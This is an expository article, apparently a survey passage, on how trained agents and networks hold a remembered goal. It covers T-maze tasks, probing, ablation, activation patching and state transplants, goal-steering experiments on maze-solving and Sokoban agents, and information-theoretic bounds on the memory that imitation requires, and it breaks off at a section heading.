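# Where an agent's goal is stored when it is shown only once

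## What it means to hold a goal in memory

In machine learning and in neuroscience, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a program in a simulated maze, a robot or a rat. Many agents pursue different objectives on different occasions, and some see the current one only once. They may receive an instruction or see a light flash at the entrance to a maze, and no later observation repeats that information. The *cue* is the observation that gives the objective and then disappears. The *delay period* runs from the cue's disappearance until the agent has to act on it. The *remembered goal* is information about the current objective that the present observation does not supply. Interpretability researchers look for it inside trained neural networks, and neuroscientists look for it in recordings from animals' brains.

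The smallest useful example is the T-maze. An agent sees a sign that means "left" or "right", walks down a blank corridor, and must turn at a junction. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) uses a version for artificial agents in which every observation is a three-digit code. In each episode, the goal is placed at random to the left or right of the junction, where the agent cannot see it. The start cell shows 011 or 110, depending on the goal's side. Every corridor cell shows 101, and the junction shows 010. The correct turn earns 4 points and the wrong one loses 0.1.

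An agent whose action depends only on the current observation turns left at the junction with some probability p. The junction looks the same after either sign, so p is the same too. The correct turn is left in half the episodes and right in the other half, so the agent succeeds with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. It averages 1.95 points at the junction, against 4 for an agent that always turns correctly. More training doesn't help, because the agent's input at the junction doesn't include which sign appeared.

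The usual remedy is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with memory, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write as

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)), with the action a(t) drawn from π(· | o(t), h(t)).

Here o(t) is the observation at step t, and h(t) is the *hidden state*, the fixed-size set of numbers that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. Training sets the functions f and π. Suppose both kinds of episode begin with the same hidden state. The sign then makes the two states differ. From the second cell on, the observations are identical, so any difference in behaviour must come from h. If the two hidden states become equal at any cell, they stay equal, because f then receives the same inputs in both episodes. The network therefore can't drop the cue halfway down the corridor and recover it at the junction.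 It has to keep the cue even while its only action is "go forward", which doesn't depend on the cue. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures, in bits, this gap between what the network must remember and what its current action requires.

An agent needs to remember only one bit to solve the T-maze, but learning to keep that bit can be difficult. Bakker's agents used long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network whose gates protect stored values from being overwritten. All ten training runs succeeded in corridors of up to 50 cells, and the success rate fell gradually beyond that. An older, simpler recurrent network began to fail in shorter corridors.

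### In view, in the state, or in the context

If the sign stood in every cell, the agent would need no memory. Agents sometimes learn to rely on seeing the cue instead of remembering it. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a task in which a column's colour shows which objects the agent should collect. The designers expected the agent to memorize the colour, but an agent with no memory learned to keep the column in sight, even in a room full of walls. In the simulations of *More Than Irrational* (2025), agents with a 70% chance of losing their memory learned to go back and look at the cue again.

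An agent can also store the cue in its own position. Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that an agent in a wide corridor may hug one wall to mark which way it should turn. It can then tell which way to turn from what it sees, without keeping the cue in its hidden state. Their T-maze prevents this by holding the agent for 280 steps in a tiny space where it can neither move nor change its observation. Without a control like this, success on a memory task is little evidence that the agent remembers the cue.

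A network that holds a goal in its hidden state must preserve that goal through every update, while using the same limited space for everything else it stores. Park and Yang (2026) point out in *When Less Memory Helps* that a fixed-size state must keep or discard each item before anyone has asked about it.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, instead stores its past inputs as a list of tokens, the *context*, and uses a mechanism called attention to look back at any of them. Park and Yang note that a transformer with full attention fits the equation above only if the "state" includes that whole list, which grows with every step. At the junction, such an agent can look back at the sign itself, provided the sign is still inside the window of inputs that the transformer can reach. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, trained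 transformer agents on T-mazes that required them to recall an observation from 1,500 steps earlier. If the window spans 40 steps and the corridor has 50, the agent loses the cue entirely, whereas a hidden state has no such cutoff, though the cue can fade from it.

For a recurrent network, we need to explain how the goal lasted. A transformer's context keeps the original goal token unchanged, so the questions are when the model attends to that token and whether it also makes a working copy that it uses instead.

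### Goal, plan, belief and habit

A successful T-maze agent remembers one bit, which researchers describe in several ways. In Bakker's version, the sign shows where the goal is. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links such corridors into an Endless T-Maze, where the two cues mean "turn left" and "turn right". *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) has two hallways with the reward on different sides, and the agent can tell from the first cell which hallway it is in. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) treats the maze as having one of two layouts, and the layout determines where the treasure is.

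So the bit could represent a destination, a movement, or a fact about the surroundings. On the last two descriptions, one could say that the agent's goal is always to reach the treasure, and the cue only tells it where the treasure is. The treasure's location is then a belief, part of the agent's *world-model content*, which is what it represents about its position, the layout and the objects around it. A planned movement is narrower than a goal, because turning left leads to the treasure from only some starting points.

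A goal built into a network's weights is in memory only in a loose sense. The weights, which are the connection strengths that define f and π, are fixed after training and can make the agent prefer the same destination in every episode. An agent that always turns left has such a goal, and it succeeds half the time. The weights also determine how the network responds to a remembered goal such as 011, but they can't record which sign appeared in the current episode.

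A plain T-maze cannot show whether an agent remembers a destination or a turn, because there is one start and one route to each destination, so each destination always requires the same turn. Psychologists faced this problem with rats in the 1940s. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the plus-shaped maze that Edward Tolman's laboratory built to determine whether rats learn places or movements. In a later variant, the experimenter always releases the rat from the north arm and always puts food in the west arm, so going west and turning right are the same behaviour. If the rat is then released from the south arm, it goes east if it learned the turn and west if it learned the place.

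That test alone is not enough to show that a rat is holding a goal in memory. The food never moved during training, so a rat that goes west may be following a preference built up over many days. The cue must also change from trial to trial, and the starting point and route must vary independently of it. Böhm and Lee (2019), in *High channel count electrophysiological recordings in prefrontal cortex*, designed a rat maze along these lines that revealed the available route only after the delay.

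Testing the agent from several starting points still doesn't separate its goal from its beliefs, because "go to the west arm" works from anywhere. Separating them requires two targets that can swap places. Suppose water is in the west arm and food is in the east, the agent starts in the south, and the cue means "water". On an ordinary trial, all four agents below go west, but they behave differently once the experimenter changes one thing.

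| What guides the agent | Start from the north instead | Water and food trade places in full view after the cue | Cue means "food" instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planned movement: "turn left" | East | West | East |
| A belief about the target's place: "it is in the west arm" | West | West | East |
| A remembered goal: "water" | West | East | East |
| A preference in the weights for the west arm | West | West | West |

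Each row has a different pattern, so three changes are enough to tell the four apart by behaviour alone. Few experiments make all three. The object-matching maze in *More Than Irrational* is a partial version of this test. Its cue is an object, and the correct end of the maze holds the same object, so the cue alone does not specify which way to turn.

### Three questions, and how to test them

Once behaviour shows that an agent remembers a goal, one can ask how the system holds it. The goal is *localized* if it is held in an identifiable part of the system. The evidence would be that changing this part alone changes the goal the agent pursues. The goal is *persistent* if it is present throughout the interval between the cue and its use. To show this, an experimenter would have to find the goal, and be able to change it, at every step of the delay and not just at the two ends. To test whether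 the goal is *separable* from world-model content, an experimenter would replace it and check that the agent's information about its position, the layout and the objects is unchanged. In rats, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) report a goal signal that is largely orthogonal to the coding of space, in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*. This finding bears on whether the goal can be read separately from spatial information, but not on whether it can be changed separately.

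A toy network shows what the methods can and can't establish. The agent moves through a corridor of ten cells, and the network's hidden state has three numbers. The first, g, is +1 after the left sign and −1 after the right sign. The second, k, takes the same values, but nothing later in the network uses it. The third, p, is the fraction of the corridor the agent has covered. The agent goes forward while p is below 1. Then it turns left if g is positive, right if g is negative, and at random if g is 0.

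A *probe* is a simple model that a researcher trains to read some variable, here the sign, from the network's internal activity. A probe on k reads the sign correctly in every episode, even though k has no effect on anything. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, warn about this kind of leftover information. They recommend a control in which the probe has to learn random labels, to catch probes flexible enough to fit anything. The probe on k passes that control easily, because the information is there even though the network doesn't use it.

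Real networks contain such numbers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. In its last layers, probes on the parts of the image that held objects read the count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that activity did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same parts read the count poorly, yet replacing the activity there did change the answer. A probe can therefore find information the model does not use and miss information it does use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result. Removing features that the probe and the model both used changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

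*Ablation* removes something and looks for damage. Setting g to 0 makes the toy agent choose at random, and setting k to 0 does nothing, so ablation gives the right answer for both. But holding p at 0 does more damage than either, because the agent never turns at all, even though p contains nothing about the sign. Damage therefore shows that a part matters for the task, but not that it holds the goal. A more precise version, amnesic probing, deletes only what a probe has found. If the probe's weights form a vector w, the edited state is h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. With w = (1, 1, 0), this removes g and k but leaves p unchanged, so the agent still walks to the junction and then guesses.

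Ablation can also miss a part that matters. If the toy were changed so that the turn depended on g + k, zeroing either number alone would leave the turn correct, because the other would still determine it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance does not prove that information goes unused.

*Activation patching* replaces activity with activity from another run instead of deleting it. Suppose an experimenter runs the original toy after the right sign and saves its numbers, then runs it again after the left sign and overwrites g with the saved −1 at the fourth cell. The agent turns right. Doing the same with p changes nothing, since p is 0.4 in both runs. The method isolates whatever differs between the two runs, and here the experimenter has varied only the sign.

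Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the patch matters. We can add a run with a blank sign, where g and k are both 0. Copying a part from the cued run into the blank run tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the correct turn, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. In the version that depends on g + k, g is sufficient but not necessary, so someone who ran only the second test would wrongly dismiss it.

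A *state transplant* applies the same idea to an agent's memory by copying all or part of one run's state into another run and then letting the agent continue by itself. Suppose the recipient in the original toy saw the left sign and is at cell 4, and the donor saw the right sign and is at cell 7. Transplanting the whole state copies p = 0.7 along with the goal, so the recipient turns right three cells too early and hits a wall. Transplanting only g makes it turn right at the junction. The first result shows that the state holds the goal, and the second shows that the goal is localized within the state and separable from the record of position. Repeating the second transplant at every cell would test whether the goal persists.

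Park and Yang ran an experiment of this form on a small four-layer recurrent model. A cue named one key, a long list of random key–value pairs followed, and the model then had to give the value for that key. Moving only the first layer's state from a cued run into an uncued run restored recall. Moving the states of the other three layers did not, and neither did moving a first-layer state from a run with the wrong key. Replacing a cued run's first-layer state with one from an uncued run made recall fail. The cue tells the model what to store rather than where to go, and the result comes from a single trained model. However, the experiment tested both whether the first layer's state was sufficient for recall and whether it was necessary, which a probe could not have done.

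## Maze solvers that can see their goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) believed they were the first to locate a goal inside a trained agent. The agent is a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Every observation shows the whole maze, including the cheese, so the mouse has no remembered goal. This makes it a useful comparison for the T-maze agents, because memory can't explain whatever researchers find inside its network.

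The mouse's network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a new grid of numbers, called a channel. The network has no hidden state, so its action depends only on the current picture. If an experimenter erased the cheese halfway through a run, the network would respond exactly as it would in a maze that never had any, and the erased cheese would affect the mouse's later moves only through the square the mouse had already reached.

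Other researchers had trained this network with the cheese always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,200 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some square, and the mouse reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. It was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the fork or from the top-right corner. So the mouse has a preference for the top right that is stored in the weights and is the same in every maze, and it also responds to the cheese in the picture.

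### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and looked at each channel. In 11 of them, the positive values followed the cheese.

They then tested these channels by activation patching, overwriting all 11 with their values from another maze. The mouse's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location. A finer measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, the probabilities of the mouse's actions shifted by 1.26% when the cheese locations were unrelated and by 0.88% when they matched. For 11 other channels picked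 at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%.

Mini and colleagues also wrote a location in by hand. They set a single number in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point in the grid that corresponds to some square of the maze, and let the network finish its computation. The mouse often walked towards that square and ignored the real cheese. To score the edit, they took the shortest path to the target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along it:

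P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t).

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. The chance of walking straight to the target is lower than these averages. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't cover.

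The mouse always starts at the bottom left and usually heads to the top right. The farther a target lies from that route, the less likely the edited mouse is to reach it. One of the researchers guessed that they could send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. Distant targets are harder partly because the unedited mouse rarely visits those squares either. The edit still made the mouse more likely to reach its target at every distance. It adds a pull towards a new place without removing the preference in the weights.

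### A belief about the cheese, or a motive to reach it

The team first described this work in a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023). In the comments, a reader asked why they called channel 55 part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". The reader argued that moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about where the cheese is, rather than its motivation. If I convince you that your umbrella is in the kitchen, you'll go to the kitchen, but I haven't changed what you want.

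One of the team replied that "motivation" was shorthand for any part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a place that depends on where the cheese is. By this definition, a channel that carries the cheese's location is part of the motive. Motives must be made of parts that are not themselves motives, and one of those parts may only register where something is. Another reply was that several channels track the cheese and seem to make the mouse pursue it under slightly different conditions. The reader agreed that motives reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give much control over a more capable agent, because it would be hard to work out which false belief makes such an agent put the red balls in the blue basket.

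I think the evidence favours the reader's description.

 

The main evidence comes from an experiment in which the team tried to make the mouse ignore the cheese. With the mouse at its starting square, they recorded the network's activity A with the cheese present and with it absent. At every later square s, they subtracted the difference:

A′(s) = A(s) − [A_cheese(start) − A_none(start)].

At the starting square, subtracting the difference gives the no-cheese activity exactly, but elsewhere it may not. Across 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. The mouse often behaved just as it did when the cheese was hidden, though in a few mazes it did not. Adding the difference had no effect, which makes sense if the difference means "there is cheese here" and the network already represents the cheese. The subtraction also worked in other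 mazes, but only if their cheese lay within about two squares of the original position, whereas an edit that removed a general liking for cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

Experiments with this mouse can't fully settle the question, because the picture supplies the goal and its location together. Cheese is the only kind of target, so if the network contains anything like a wish for cheese, it is the same in every maze. Patching from another maze can therefore change the cheese's location but not the wish. To change the goal alone, an experimenter would need a second kind of target, as in the maze with water and food. The experiments also can't show whether a goal persists once it is out of sight, because the cheese stays in the picture throughout a run and keeps the cheese channels active.

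### Several kinds of target

A later experiment used Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers, and its input was also a picture of the maze. Since the picture shows which keys are left, the agent can work out its next target without remembering anything.

The researchers replayed the same walk through a T-shaped maze four times, with a different object at the end each time. In the third and fourth layers, the same channels responded to all four objects. Their activity rose and fell in almost the same way during the walk, but at a different overall level for each object. The correlation between objects averaged 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

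If the level of activity distinguishes the targets, shifting it might change which one the agent pursues. To test this, the researchers put the four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The unedited agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials, in keeping with the order it had learned. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer, it went to the green key first in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. The agent could still find its way around in most trials.

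The edit may work by changing what the network represents about the state of the game, rather than by setting the goal directly. During a game, strongly negative values cover the regions that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the mean went from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Adding a constant therefore makes the start of the game resemble a later stage, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. This would again be a change in world-model content, and the new target would follow from it. This explanation doesn't account for why lowering the activity sends the agent to the red key, and the researchers had to find the effective constants by trying a range of values.

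In another edit, they set the activity over three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent went to the fourth. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided those three arms, so the edit acted on places regardless of which objects were there.

### A stored plan with the targets in view

The cheese network can't carry information from one step to the next, but some agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban can. The player pushes four boxes onto four target squares and can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The whole board stays in view. The agents use a recurrent design called DRC, with three layers that each update three times before every move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each with one number per square of the board.

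Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that used only the 32 numbers at that square did far better than probes that used the board.

To check whether the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues added the probes' weight vectors to the hidden state. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of levels, depending on which layer they edited. In similar levels for boxes, it pushed the box along the long route in 56.2% to 80.6% of levels. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in at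 most 34% of the levels testing the agent's route and 32% of those testing the box's route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that one can read the plan from individual channels without a probe. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels in a trained DRC network as path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for instance, means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Another 8 channels mostly mark the targets, though some mark boxes or the agent.

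One experiment tested what the network needs to remember. The researchers set the stored values of some channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the observation and the remaining channels. This removes only the information from earlier steps that the network can't recompute. Zeroing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while zeroing the other 37 channels, which include the 8 that mostly mark targets, lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since zeroing a random 37 of them lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The network relies heavily on moves it has already worked out, and much less on any stored record of the targets, which it can read again from the next observation.

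Some of the stored moves won't happen until much later. Suppose two boxes will pass over the same square, the first going right and the second going down. A long-term channel holds "down" for that square while a short-term channel holds "right". After the first box passes, the "right" signal fades and no longer blocks the short-term "down" channel, which then takes over the stored move from the long-term channel.

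The network builds these paths from what is on the board. Filters that respond to boxes and targets activate the path channels around those boxes and targets. The recurrent weights then extend the paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and weaken it, so another route can emerge. If two directions are active at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

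The hidden state here holds a plan, not a goal. The objective of getting boxes onto targets is the same in every level and is built into the weights, while the board shows where the targets are. If a Sokoban agent loses its plan, it can make another from the board if it has time, whereas a T-maze agent can't recover a lost cue. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps before its first move, and the plans they decoded with probes became more accurate as it waited. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that such an agent also learns to "pace" before acting, which gives it extra time to compute.

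A stored path from a box to a target arguably also stores a goal for that box, since there are four targets and the board doesn't assign each box to a particular one. Bush and colleagues show a case in which the agent switches a box to a different target while still forming its plan. But the choice of target only serves the fixed objective of filling all the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues also list no group of channels that records this choice separately from the path, although they could not interpret 21 of the channels.

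### Patching one layer or all of them

A language model can also have its goal in view, because the prompt stays in its context. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid written as text, with one token for each square, and asked it for one move at a time towards a goal square. They showed it the whole grid at every step, partly so that the task would not depend on memory. They had also tried hiding the unexplored squares, but GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, then retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends.

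A probe on the model's activity just before it began to reason identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The probe's predicted goal position was, on average, less than two squares from the true one. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and it identified the goal less reliably.

Arghal and colleagues then used activation patching to find where the model holds the information that determines its move. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent, and kept only pairs whose grids shared no best move and for which the model chose correctly in both. They copied activity from one run into the other at layer 7, 15 or 23, or at all layers at once. They tried this on the tokens for the whole grid, on those for the changed squares alone, and on the tokens just before and just after the reasoning.

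Patching a single layer changed the model's move in 0 of 456 runs. Patching all layers changed it every time if the patch covered the grid tokens or the token immediately before the move. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the model still made that move in 144 of 144 runs, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

We learn little about where the goal is from the success of the all-layer patch, because patching every layer comes close to replacing the input. The tokens after the grid get their information about it by attending to the grid tokens at each layer. If an experimenter overwrites the grid tokens at every layer, the later tokens receive the other grid's values, and the model computes its move as if the prompt had contained that grid. Patching the token just before the move has a similar problem. The last layer's activity at that token determines what the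 model writes next, so copying it also copies the other run's answer.

A single-layer patch does test localization, but it can fail for several reasons. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across layers. Later tokens may also pick up the goal from the grid before layer 7, in which case patching the grid at layer 7 comes too late. Layer 23 is near the end of the model, so patching the grid there can have little effect on later tokens. Patching different ranges of layers could help distinguish these explanations.

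The cheese network is easier to patch at a single layer because everything it uses from the picture must pass through 32,768 numbers halfway through the network. Replacing all of them would amount to replacing the picture, while replacing 11 channels is a narrower test. Transplanting an agent's whole state is more informative during the delay after the goal is shown, because the current observation can no longer be the source of the goal.

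## How much of the goal must be remembered

An agent that sees a cue once may need to remember all of it, part of it or none of it, depending on what it must do later and what it will see in the meantime. It helps to know how much it must remember before looking for the goal inside its network. In their work on minimal recurrent behavioural memory, Li and colleagues calculate the least memory a recurrent network needs to reproduce exactly the behaviour of an expert, a fixed policy that the network has to imitate.

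Memory is measured here as entropy, in bits. Two equally likely signs have an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely combinations have 2 bits, and R equally likely possibilities have log₂ R bits. Unequal odds lower the entropy. If the left sign appeared in nine episodes out of ten, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, although the agent would still need two distinguishable states. In the formulas below, "| O" means that the calculation leaves out whatever the current observation O already shows.

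### What the current action needs, and what later actions need

The *behavioural quotient*, G, groups together situations that look the same to the agent and in which the expert chooses its action with the same probabilities. The agent then needs H(G | O) bits to choose its current action. Suppose a robot handles an object with one of 512 equally likely hidden masses. If the expert grips every object in the same way, there is one group and the robot needs 0 bits to choose the grip, even though identifying the mass would take 9. If the expert grips from the left for the 256 lighter masses and from the right for the 256 heavier ones, the robot needs 1 bit, and the other 8 don't affect the grip.

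In the corridor of the T-maze, H(G | O) is 0, even though the network has to remember the sign until the junction. Li and colleagues therefore compare whole histories, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far, and work backwards from the last step. At the last step, two histories are *compatible* if they end in the same observation and the expert behaves the same way after both. At any earlier step, they must also remain compatible after every pair of next action and next observation that can follow both.

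We consider only continuations that can follow both histories. If the next observation is bound to differ between them, the agent can use it to distinguish the histories without having stored the difference in memory.

Theorem 1 applies when compatibility is transitive at every step, meaning that if history A is compatible with B, and B with C, then A is compatible with C. Histories then fall into separate classes, Γ, and the least memory needed at step t is H(Γₜ | Oₜ). The theorem also requires that each observation can go with only finitely many groups of behaviour, and that the agent's history determines how the expert behaves, so the expert can't act on private information. Finally, it requires the action probabilities to match exactly for imitation to count as perfect.

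The network can't use less memory than this, for the same reason that a T-maze agent can't forget the sign halfway through the maze. If its memory and observation are the same after two histories, it will act the same way after both for as long as the two futures agree. A perfect imitator can therefore merge only compatible histories. A network that stores only the class uses this minimum at every step, because it can compute the next class from the current class, its last action and the new observation.

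The difference H(Γ | O) − H(G | O) is *anticipatory memory*, information that the network carries only because a later action will need it.

### Two cues, a wait, a grasp and a placement

Suppose a robot sees two lights. One shows whether to grasp an object from the left or the right, and the other shows whether to place it in the near or the far slot. The lights go out, and the robot waits, grasps the object, carries it and places it. The four combinations are equally likely, and the expert waits and carries the same way in all of them.

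After the placement, nothing remains to be decided, so all four histories are compatible and the agent must remember 0 bits. During the carry, near and far histories are incompatible because the same continuation leads to different placements. Left-near and right-near are compatible because the grasp is over and both end in the near slot. That leaves two classes, or 1 bit. During the first wait, left and right histories are incompatible because they lead to different grasps. Left-near and left-far lead to the same grasp, but they are incompatible because they lead to different placements, as are right-near and right-far. That makes four classes, or 2 bits.

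| Stage | Current action needs | Memory must hold | Anticipatory memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wait | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Grasp | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Carry | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Placement | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Afterwards | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The requirement falls from 2 bits to 1 to 0 as the robot uses each cue. An older measure, from *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016), estimates a lower bound on the memory an agent must have from its behaviour alone. It calculates how much the past reveals about an action once the current observation is known. Here the bound is 1 bit for the grasp and 1 bit for the placement. No single action depends on both cues, so the measure can't detect that the robot had to hold 2 bits at once.

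Now suppose the slot light comes on again at the moment of placement. The near and far cases then lead to different observations, so no continuation that reaches the placement can follow both, and the two cases are compatible. The robot can forget the slot as soon as the light first goes out, so it needs 1 bit until the grasp and none during the carry. Li and colleagues built a small task of this kind. A network trained to predict the expert's future actions without access to the future observations held 2.06 bits before the grasp and 1.29 after it, so it was storing a cue that it would see again.

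A cue can also reappear in the surroundings without a light. In another task, a robot arm weighs an object by lifting it, puts it down and waits. The mass determines which side of the object the arm must then grasp and which slot it must carry the object to. With four possible masses, the robot must remember 2 bits until the grasp and 0 afterwards, because the arm sags again at the second lift and reveals the mass. In the first recordings, the robot did not need memory during the wait either. The loaded arm had set objects down 1 to 11 mm too far forward, and a probe could read the mass from the scene with 88.5% accuracy. The researchers had to add a fixture that returned each object to its original position.

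### When histories do not fall into classes

Compatibility is not always transitive. Suppose an agent sees sign A, B or C with equal probability and then enters a coloured room. The room is red or green after A, always white after B, and red or blue after C. In the red room, the expert turns left after A and right after C. In the other rooms, the colour alone determines the turn.

A and B never lead to the same room, so they are compatible, and so are B and C. But A and C conflict in the red room. The network can store B together with A or together with C, as long as it keeps A and C apart. Either way it has two groups, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and needs

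−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The current action needs 0 bits, and separate states for all three signs would take 1.585.

In general, a *closed compatible state assignment* replaces the classes of Theorem 1. It sorts histories into groups so that every pair within a group is compatible, and members of a group stay together after any continuation they share. The least memory is the lowest entropy of any such sorting. A computer can try every sorting only for small problems. For one corridor task with up to 384 histories at a step, the search had not finished after 25 minutes. Li and colleagues found the exact answer for this task by proving a lower bound and then constructing a sorting that met it.

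The theory also gives exact figures only for perfect imitation. If the network is allowed to turn the wrong way in 10% of T-maze episodes, the information it needs at the junction falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. When memory must last over several steps, this calculation gives only a lower bound.

A related measure for language-model agents avoids the problem with transitivity. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, count the groups of histories that an agent must tell apart to finish its task and take log₂ of that number. They assume that every history faces the same set of possible future inputs, so the groups never overlap. In their example, an agent has been exploring the code behind a timezone bug and still has to name the file to edit and choose between two date formats. Six explorations lead to four different pairs of answers, so the agent needs 2 bits.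 The measure doesn't depend on probabilities, so a rare cue counts as much as a common one.

An agent may fail to keep the information it needs even when it has room for it. In one task, the storage could hold all 16 earlier results that might still matter. The agent's accuracy was 41.0% when it discarded whichever result it had used least recently, compared with 93.4% when it kept the right 16. Restoring the missing results raised accuracy to 93.4%, while adding irrelevant ones raised it only to 44.4%.

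### How much trained networks carry

Comparing a network with the theory requires measuring how much the network remembers. Li and colleagues trained recurrent policies whose only memory from one step to the next is an entry chosen from a small codebook. The codebook usually has 16 entries, so this memory can hold at most 4 bits. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalizes the entropy of the code. The researchers first check whether a trained network's code contains the required information, and call the run *sufficient* if it does. They check for additional information only in sufficient runs, because a network that has forgotten the cue also has low entropy.

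In a T-maze with R equally likely cues, an agent must remember log₂ R bits all along the corridor, which is 1 bit for two cues and 2 bits for four. Sufficient runs carried between 1.00 and 1.50 bits with two cues and exactly 2.00 bits with four, and they carried nothing after the junction. This agreement is informative because the first observation also showed an irrelevant texture, which the networks could have stored.

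The clearest test of whether a network stores irrelevant facts used a robot arm and an object whose hidden mass had 4 to 512 possible values. The mass changes how the arm moves but never which action the expert chooses, and the robot sees the correct slot only shortly before placing the object. The network therefore needs to remember 0 bits during the grasp. The networks stored at most 0.10 bits, of which at most 0.04 concerned the mass, and completed 91% to 99% of episodes. With 512 possible masses, they stored 0.03 bits.

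The researchers then trained networks that also had to report the mass from the same code, and gave them codebooks of up to 1,024 entries. The codes in these networks carried 2.25 bits with 4 masses and 8.71 bits with 512. With 512 masses, their success rate was 19%, compared with 99% for the networks that only imitated. When the researchers gave the mass its own separate code, the robot succeeded in 90% to 97% of episodes, while that second code carried another 4.1 to 6.0 bits. Storing the mass therefore did not in itself cause the failures.

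A cue can contain irrelevant detail. In another task, the robot saw one of up to 512 numbers, but the expert's grasp depended only on which quarter of the range the number fell in, and its placement only on which half. In sufficient runs, the robot carried about 2 bits before the grasp, whether there were 32, 128 or 512 numbers. An agent's memory of its instruction may therefore contain much less than the instruction did, and failing to recover the exact cue with a probe does not show that the goal is missing.

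Trained networks do not always discard information once they no longer need it. On the task with two decisions, sufficient runs from ordinary training carried 2.00 bits during the first wait and 1.38 after the grasp, when 1 bit was enough. In a standard memory test, an agent sees several bits and much later has to repeat one of them. Only the requested bit matters once the question arrives, but sufficient runs that had stored 3 bits still carried 2.69 on average. The question comes at the final step, so training put little pressure on the network to forget. An agent's memory may therefore contain information left over from a decision it has already made.

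### When the measurement is too low

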